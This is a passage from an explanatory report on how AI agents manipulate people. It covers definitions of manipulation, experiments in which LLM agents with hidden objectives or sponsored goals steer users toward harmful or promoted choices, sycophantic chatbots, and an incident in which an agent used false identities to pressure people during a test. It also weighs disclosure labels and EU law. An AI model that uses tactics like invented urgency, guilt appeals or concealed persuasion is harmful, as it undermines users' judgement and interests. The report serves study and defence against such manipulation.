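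*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator deliberately steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the person isn't aware of this and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, usually happen in the open. People who discover the manipulation feel "played" because they hadn't understood why they were acting as they did.

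Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for this definition because the target almost always notices them. Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator in such cases is trying to hide the tactic and failing, so the manipulation is only attempted. Evidence from AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, makes this reply less convincing. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user and say goodbye to popular companion apps 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app tried to delay the exit, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

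In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. Participants also rated these tactics as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, so some manipulation seems to work even when it isn't well hidden.

Another definition drops the requirement of secrecy and counts influence as manipulation if it bypasses a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a definition of this kind, which also covers influence that weakens someone's capacity to reason. Guilt trips can therefore count as manipulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bypassing test is too demanding if applied strictly, because someone who gives in to guilt or peer pressure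 is still thinking. Deception even depends on the target's reasoning, as when a customer believes a false claim about a product and sensibly decides to buy it.

Defining manipulation as exploiting a weakness covers both hidden and open tactics, but the definition must also specify which habits count as weaknesses. Trusting a knowledgeable adviser is usually sensible, yet a dishonest adviser exploits that trust. Someone might manipulate people even with accurate information, by selecting it to produce a particular decision. This matters for AI agents because they persuade people mainly by giving them information.

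### Four dimensions for AI systems

Philosophers developed these definitions for people, who have motives to hide. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adapts them to AI systems that may steer people without anyone planning it. The paper describes such influence by its incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if changing her behaviour, beliefs or feelings would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking for a path from the system's actions through the person to the reward. A video recommender rewarded for viewing time has this incentive, because its suggestions change what a user likes, and her tastes determine how long she watches later. Training for results over a longer period gives the system more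 opportunity to influence people, since habits take time to form. Manipulation can also occur without such an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative phrasing from the human writing it learned from.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when its behaviour makes sense as part of a plan for reaching an objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible either way. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes an agent that used false identities to pressure real people during the Institute's cyber security test, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The attempt failed, and the Institute could not say how far the agent had treated the situation as a fictional test.

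Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

Influence harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Measuring harm requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to make because people change all the time. Someone who follows the news through a recommender, for example, should end up with different beliefs. Influence can also do good without much thought on the person's part. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, largely because opting out takes effort.

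### One purchase, three versions

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to help her choose between two vacuum cleaners. The cheaper one would suit her small flat, and the more expensive one has features she may not need.

In the honest version, the agent asks about her flat, compares the two models and explains why it recommends the cheaper one. In the second version, the operator earns a commission on the more expensive model and has trained the agent to bring in commissions. The agent doesn't mention this, but everything it tells her about that model's suction and warranty is true. In the third version, the agent also falsely claims that only two are left and that the price will rise in an hour.

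| | Honest advice | Hidden commission | Invented urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | To help her choose well | To earn the commission | To earn the commission |
| Intent | To find the better fit | To sell the dearer model | To sell it before she can compare |
| Covertness | Low | High | She notices the rush but not the lie |
| Harm | Unlikely | Only if the dearer model suits her less | Likely, since she has less time to think |

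If an agent recommends a more expensive model to earn a hidden commission, whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. The agent conceals its aim, which is enough if hidden influence is the test. But its reasons are true and the customer can weigh them, so it is harder to argue that the agent has bypassed her reasoning. She can't discount its advice as she would a salesperson's, though, because she thinks the agent is working for her. If the more expensive model happens to suit her better, her only loss is the chance to judge the advice properly.

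Invented urgency is easier to classify as manipulation because it hides the agent's aim, cuts her thinking short and exploits her fear of missing out. It would be manipulative even if the agent were pushing the right vacuum cleaner, although the same claim would be useful information if it were true.

If the operator disclosed the commission, its aim would no longer be hidden. An experiment could test whether the customer would then choose differently.

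### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments close to the commission case. The researchers let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an AI agent running on one of five recent models.

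The detection score in the table measures how accurately participants identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Agent, shown first with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Agent told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
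| Agent told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Agent told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving sponsored books to the front made little difference, but an agent that argued for them nearly tripled their share of choices. Adding a warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 points, which could be chance. Disclosure may therefore stop an influence from counting as hidden without making it much weaker. When the agent had to hide its persuasion, its effect fell by about 20 points, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than they did on the search page.

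It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, although an agent that promotes a fifth of a catalogue will often miss the book that would have suited a reader best. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the conditions. After participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups whose agents had tried to persuade them.

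Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents had created genuine conviction. But roughly two thirds of participants in every condition preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so many of these choices can't have mattered much to them. People may be harder to steer when the stakes are higher, such as when they are choosing a mortgage.

### Steering people towards worse options

Researchers had trained systems to steer people before conversational agents became common. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an adversary on a computer model of how people learn and choose. The adversary then steered real participants in simple tasks, for instance by controlling when each of two options gave a reward. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a video game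 in which two players cook together. Their agent learned from recorded games how to move its partner towards a better strategy. The agent didn't explain what it was doing, but its influence helped the team, so covertness alone can't be a measure of harm.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that used conversation to steer people. Each of the 233 participants played someone facing three decisions, which were either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying a product that probably didn't exist, buying one with a costly subscription and, for emotional problems, blaming oneself. Participants rated the four options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns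 and then rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third agent had the same scoring system and a list of established psychological tactics.

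| Change in the preferred option | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The manipulative agents increased harmful shifts by roughly 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. The table uses figures from the paper's results section. The abstract gives a somewhat smaller but still large gap for purchases, 62.3% versus 35.8%.

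Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, because the list of tactics made no clear difference. But both manipulative agents also received each participant's personality profile and instructions to take account of the person's vulnerabilities, so the experiment can't show what an agent with only a hidden objective would have done.

Between 76% and 87% of participants still described the manipulative agents as helpful. In the purchase decisions, 13% of those who had the simpler manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose agent had the list of tactics. The tactics may have made the agent's motive easier to notice without making the agent more effective. The experiment's main weakness is that nobody bought anything or had a real quarrel to resolve. People may give up a preference more easily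 when it belongs to a character they are playing.

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for or against a public policy, for one of two investment funds, or for one of two health supplements. For some participants, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. For others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

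The table shows how many people switched to the side that the model or cards favoured, out of those who started on the opposite side. The percentages come from the published counts.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of responses containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. The instruction didn't clearly increase switching on policy or investments. It did on health, but there the model without the instruction did no better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. However, the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have used these appeals more on people who were already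 resisting.

Talking to the model about investments also made people more likely to risk money. About 60% of those who had talked to either version of the model risked part of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards.

Because manipulative tactics don't reliably predict whether people change their minds, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms. Process harm is the attempt to undermine someone's reasoning, and outcome harm is a change in belief or behaviour that goes against that person's interests. A failed guilt trip causes only process harm. The switching rates are an imperfect measure of outcome harm, since they include people who changed their minds because they heard a good argument.

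Process harm is also difficult to measure. Another language model counted the tactics in the conversations. Its judgements matched experts' on 95% of clear examples, but matched human raters' on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. Even with the full transcript, a reader may not be able to tell whether an agent was manipulating someone or just arguing hard.

There is less evidence on urgency by itself. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people AI responses with and without manipulative framing. On their own 0-to-1 index of vulnerability, appeals to authority scored 0.58, emotional urgency 0.53 and neutral responses 0.22. The index combines compliance, trust and emotional reactions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more people did what the AI suggested.

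### Is it bad to be led without noticing?

Autonomy is a person's ability to decide for reasons she recognises as her own. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence weakens it even when the outcome is good. People are always under some influence, but they can usually notice it, think about it and allow for it when they decide. They can't do this when the influence is hidden, so they act for reasons they can't recognise and towards ends they may not share. A benefit can justify hidden influence, as it might when a canteen places healthy food at eye level to get people to eat better, but it has to outweigh the loss of autonomy.

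The shopping agent shows why this might matter in practice. If the products that earn the operator a commission always happen to be the best ones for the customer, she has no reason to complain about her purchases. But her good results depend on the operator's interests continuing to match her own, and she has no way of noticing when they no longer do.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, objects that establishing a loss of autonomy takes testing, not just argument. The experiments on harmful steering measured particular choices, so they don't provide that test. A person who picks the wrong fitness tracker after one conversation may decide as independently as ever the next day. To find a lasting loss, researchers would have to follow people who use such an agent for months, then see how well they choose without it.

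There is also a case for being led, since nobody can check most of what they rely on. Patients follow doctors, and committees often follow the member who knows the subject best. Someone who knows her own limits, picks a good adviser and takes the advice has her own reasons for doing so, even if she couldn't reproduce the adviser's reasoning. On this view, an analyst who lets an agent choose a statistical method gives up no more control than one who follows a senior colleague.

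Some influence is also unavoidable. An agent that helps someone choose has to mention one option first, as a surgeon has to start with either the survival rate or the death rate. Some defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) conclude that choosing the order deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a counterexample: a man on a crowded underground train can't help bumping into other passengers, but the crowding doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

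An agent's expertise justifies following it knowingly much better than it justifies being led by it without noticing. A patient knows that she is following her doctor and roughly what the doctor is trying to achieve, and she can get a second opinion. The shopping agent's customer knows that she is taking advice but is wrong about its purpose, so the arrangement she agreed to is not the one she is in.

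One way to test endorsement is to tell people how an agent influenced them and ask whether they still accept that influence. Salvi and colleagues came close to this when they revealed the sponsorship. Most readers who had kept their books chose to keep them again, but they were deciding whether they wanted the book, not whether they approved of the persuasion. People also tend to stand by choices they have already made.

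### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People can also hand decisions to AI openly. In November 2026, AI companies publicly disagreed about how far people should go in doing so. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to the report, some people at Anthropic thought that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans.

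The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes two of Anthropic's rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned against a loss of "agency and control".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his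 earlier remarks on the subject.

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei opposed handing governance to AI but thought more independence for it "clearly desirable in many cases", including tasks such as driving a car and designing a cancer drug. None of the three men defended giving up human control, so their published statements differ less than the headlines suggest. All three lead AI work at competing companies, so each has a reason to present his own position as the safe one.

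Governing and doing a task may be hard to keep separate. The farm analysts made their own recommendations, but the agent shaped those recommendations by choosing the method. Similarly, a parliament could keep every final vote and still lose much of its control if agents chose the measures and methods in the reports its members relied on.

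## What protects people's own judgement?

Telling people they are dealing with an AI barely changes how much it influences them, but telling them which view it has been instructed to promote halved its influence in one large experiment. There is less evidence for other safeguards, such as asking for a person's view before the agent gives its own, and several are only proposals. European law relies mostly on telling people they are dealing with an AI.

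### Labels that name the machine

AI labels are meant to make people read machine-written messages more critically. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

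The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about one point less among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, a difference that could be chance. It rose almost exactly as much with the AI label as with no label. The researchers chose issues on which few people hold firm views, so the messages had a large effect that a label could have reduced. But the AI label also called the model an expert, which may have offset some distrust. Among older readers, support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

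*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured whether readers changed their minds, which can happen even when people think poorly of an argument.

### Labels that reveal the aim

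In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared a plain AI label with a fuller disclosure. Their 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no label, and another saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. For the third group, the card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it was supposed to hide its goal.

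| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label may have failed partly because it gave people no new information. At least 98% in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. This can't be the whole explanation, because a label also made no clear difference in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where only 31% of readers without one thought an AI had written the message.

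People who knew the chatbot's aim argued against it more in their heads. They didn't cut the conversation short, and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a card. However, all participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas a voter outside the study could read the card and close the window. The researchers also can't tell which part of the card mattered, and its effect may fade once people have seen many such cards.

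A smaller shift in opinion isn't necessarily better, because someone who discounts everything a chatbot tells her will also discount what is true. The experiment shows that people became more resistant, but not that they became better at separating good arguments from bad ones.

Operators also have little reason to volunteer this information. Participants who saw the full card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it, while the plain label had neither effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

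An agent may also favour one side because of its training, in which case there is no instruction to disclose. The agent in the farm trial had clear preferences even when nobody assigned it a side. An operator could run an agent many times on a typical task and publish what it tends to choose, but this is only a proposal.

### Warnings that change opinions of the AI

Warnings about an AI's behaviour don't always reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no banner and others saw one of three:

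- The chatbot is an AI.
- It may agree with them even when they are wrong.
- It may do so, and this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective. But people who saw them were about as convinced they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner.

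The data don't fully rule out a useful effect from the warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the likely range for the two explicit warnings extends to a reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were in the right. The most severe warning increased people's willingness to make amends negligibly, if at all. Both explicit warnings made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, which could protect them in the long run.

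The flattery warning stated only that the chatbot "may" agree too readily, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card named the exact position the chatbot would defend. That could explain why only the card clearly reduced influence. People may also find it easier to discount a claim about public policy than a flattering account of their own behaviour. But even "Sponsored" labels on the exact books an agent was promoting made little clear difference in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop. Disclosing an agent's aim is promising, but one experiment on political opinions isn't enough to justify relying on it elsewhere.

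### Asking first and arguing both sides

If an agent speaks first, its suggestion can become the starting point for a person's thinking. Designers of decision software have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing functions, features that make users think before they accept advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes several. The software can ask users to decide before it shows a recommendation, make them wait for it, or let them choose whether to see it.

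*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment from before chatbots became common, found that features designed to make people think about an AI's recommendations reduced overreliance more than explanations did. These features most helped people who enjoy demanding thought, so they may do the least for the people who most need them. Users also gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so a company competing for users would be tempted to remove them.

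That experiment was about catching incorrect advice, but an agent that favours one of two defensible methods makes no mistake to catch. Stating a view beforehand also doesn't stop people from changing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants all recorded their opinion before the chatbot spoke, and without the fuller disclosure they still moved about 13 points. In the farm trial, which method the agent favoured seemed to matter less, though still a lot, when the analyst had already taken a side. This suggests asking analysts for their view first would help somewhat, though those who spoke up early may have been harder to sway anyway.

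Asking people for their own judgement first also leaves a record. If an analyst writes down her preferred method and reasons before consulting the agent, a reviewer can later check how often she changed her mind and in which direction. Without that record, the final report may contain only the agent's arguments in the analyst's words.

Another proposal is to make the agent present the best case for each option. This addresses the problem the researchers identified in the farm trial, that the agent had argued for only one side. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that flattering chatbots could offer several perspectives or ask questions that help people reason through a conflict. Neither experiment tested these ideas.

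An agent that presents a case for each of two options can still favour one by putting it first, giving it better evidence, or returning to it whenever the person hesitates. But it would have to mention at least one reason to choose the other. The approach suits decisions with two or more reasonable answers. On a factual question with one right answer, making an equally forceful case for a wrong answer would do harm.

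### Protecting a group

One proposal is to limit the number of agents in a group, but there is no reliable threshold for doing so. In the description game, groups with a moderate share of agents agreed less than groups with a small or large share, so fewer agents didn't always mean less disruption. A limit would also have to account for how many different models the agents run on.

Mixing models could help if their leans differ. In the earlier example, ten teams chose between two equally good methods, and each team followed its agent's lean 86% of the time. Suppose that five teams now use an agent that leans one way and five use an agent that leans the other way:

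| Agents used by the ten teams | Chance that at least eight teams choose the same method |
|---|---|
| No lean | 11% |
| One shared lean | 85% |
| Two opposite leans, five teams each | 2% |

When two models lean in opposite directions, a false consensus is less likely than with no agents at all. But models from different companies may still lean the same way. If each model's lean were an independent coin flip, the two would match half the time, and the chance of a lopsided result would be about 43%. Mixing models also doesn't protect the individual analyst, who is as likely as before to follow whichever agent she has.

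Evidence that different models respond differently is limited. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) told Claude Code and Codex to look for support for a hypothesis and compared their methods with those in ordinary runs. Across 193 methodological decisions, the changes in one agent's choices were unrelated to the changes in the other's. This result is encouraging, but the study had only 20 runs per condition and involved no people. It also doesn't show that the two agents' ordinary preferences differ.

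### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation and requires some disclosure, while its Platform Work Directive covers automated management on digital labour platforms. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's dates in July 2026. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
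| AI Act ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for employment systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for national laws under the Platform Work Directive | 2 December 2026 |

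The Omnibus left the ban on manipulation unchanged. It added two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation is narrow. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* sets out four conditions that must all hold. Somebody must market or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice they otherwise wouldn't have made. Finally, that choice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever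 is higher.

The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it also covers a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, provided the other conditions hold. But the non-binding guidelines leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms. It also lists factors that determine whether harm is significant, including how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are.

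A shopping agent that invents a shortage to sell a vacuum cleaner is using a deceptive technique, but the buyer's loss is probably too small for the AI Act's ban to apply. Consumer law may still apply. According to the European Commission's guidelines, even accurate information can be misleading under that law if its presentation distorts a buyer's decision. An agent that hides its sales commission could therefore break consumer law even if everything it tells the buyer is true.

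Article 50 applies more widely but requires less. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50(1) does not require the provider to reveal whose interests the agent serves or which option it has been instructed to favour. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that this information made a difference in their experiment, whereas the AI label did not. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor.

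The duty covers agents as well as chatbots. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the European Commission's guidelines include any agent that can deal with people during its work, for example while negotiating or making appointments. But according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty doesn't cover systems that work only in the background or don't have a genuine two-way exchange with people. An agent that divides a group's money without talking to anyone may therefore have no duty to identify itself under Article 50(1), even though it may have more power than a chatbot.

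An agent that openly leads people can still do most of what the experiments tested. It can set rules, give instructions, move first, argue for one side and propose who receives what, as long as it meets the disclosure duty and avoids the prohibited practices. For example, it can't infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Neither article requires it to ask for a person's view first or present the case against its own recommendation. Stricter rules for high-risk systems will cover employment, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that they won't apply until December 2027.

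### Workers under automated management

The Platform Work Directive protects people who work through digital labour platforms. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists its main provisions: a presumption that platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise, stricter rules on automated monitoring and decisions, and a duty to consult workers' representatives about algorithms. According to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*, the directive also aims for human oversight of algorithmic management.

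The definition of a platform is broad, but it doesn't cover every workplace with an AI manager. The business must provide its service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, at a customer's request, and must organise people's paid work using automated monitoring or decisions. A delivery app easily meets these conditions, but the Stockholm café managed by the agent Mona probably doesn't, because its baristas serve customers at a counter.

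A directive works through national laws, and many countries were late in writing them. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, August 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech draft law wasn't due to take effect until 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May and didn't plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Protection may therefore depend for some time on where a person works.

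Germany also has a problem with the duty to consult. In January 2026 its Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council, the elected body that represents employees, because control through an app doesn't replace the organisational leadership that the law requires. An app may therefore direct couriers' whole working day while the employer has nobody to consult on their behalf, because no human leads them locally. Spain goes further than the directive in one respect, since its duty of transparency can apply to any employer that uses algorithms in employment decisions.

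### Could voters instruct a government's agents?

Most safeguards try to weaken an agent's influence, but a government could also use that influence openly. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) starts from the farm trial and asks what would happen if citizens voted on parts of a government's system prompt, the instructions its agents receive before every task. The prompt could also include the country's constitution. Civil servants would still make their own decisions, but their agents would nudge thousands of those decisions in the direction voters had chosen. Lasser thinks this could reduce the need to trust officials to keep their promises.

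Nobody has tested this thought experiment on a government. The farm trial suggests one difficulty. Voters might approve an instruction to "raise farm productivity", but it wouldn't specify how to measure productivity, so the agent would choose a measure based on preferences that voters never saw. If the instructions covered every such choice, few voters could read them.

Telling civil servants what their agent is instructed to favour might also change its influence on them. They could discount its advice, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did, or follow it more readily because an elected majority supports it. The farm trial doesn't show which would happen, because its analysts didn't know about their agent's bias.

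Lasser sees dangers even if the steering works. Officials who disagree or hesitate slow a government down, but they also catch mistakes. If every department's agents pushed in the same direction, decisions would become less varied, and one bad instruction could cause failures everywhere at once. Minorities would need protection too, because a majority could use the agents to favour itself in thousands of routine decisions.

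Public control would therefore require more than a vote on the agents' instructions. Citizens would need to know that the agents run on the published instructions, and independent examiners would have to test what the agents recommend in practice. Officials would need the time and authority to overrule them, along with a record of when they did. The government would also need to be able to inspect or replace its supplier's model, because published instructions don't reveal a lean that a company has trained into it. Lasser points out that such a lean is much harder to see than one in a prompt, and that it gives companies a power no unelected body should have.
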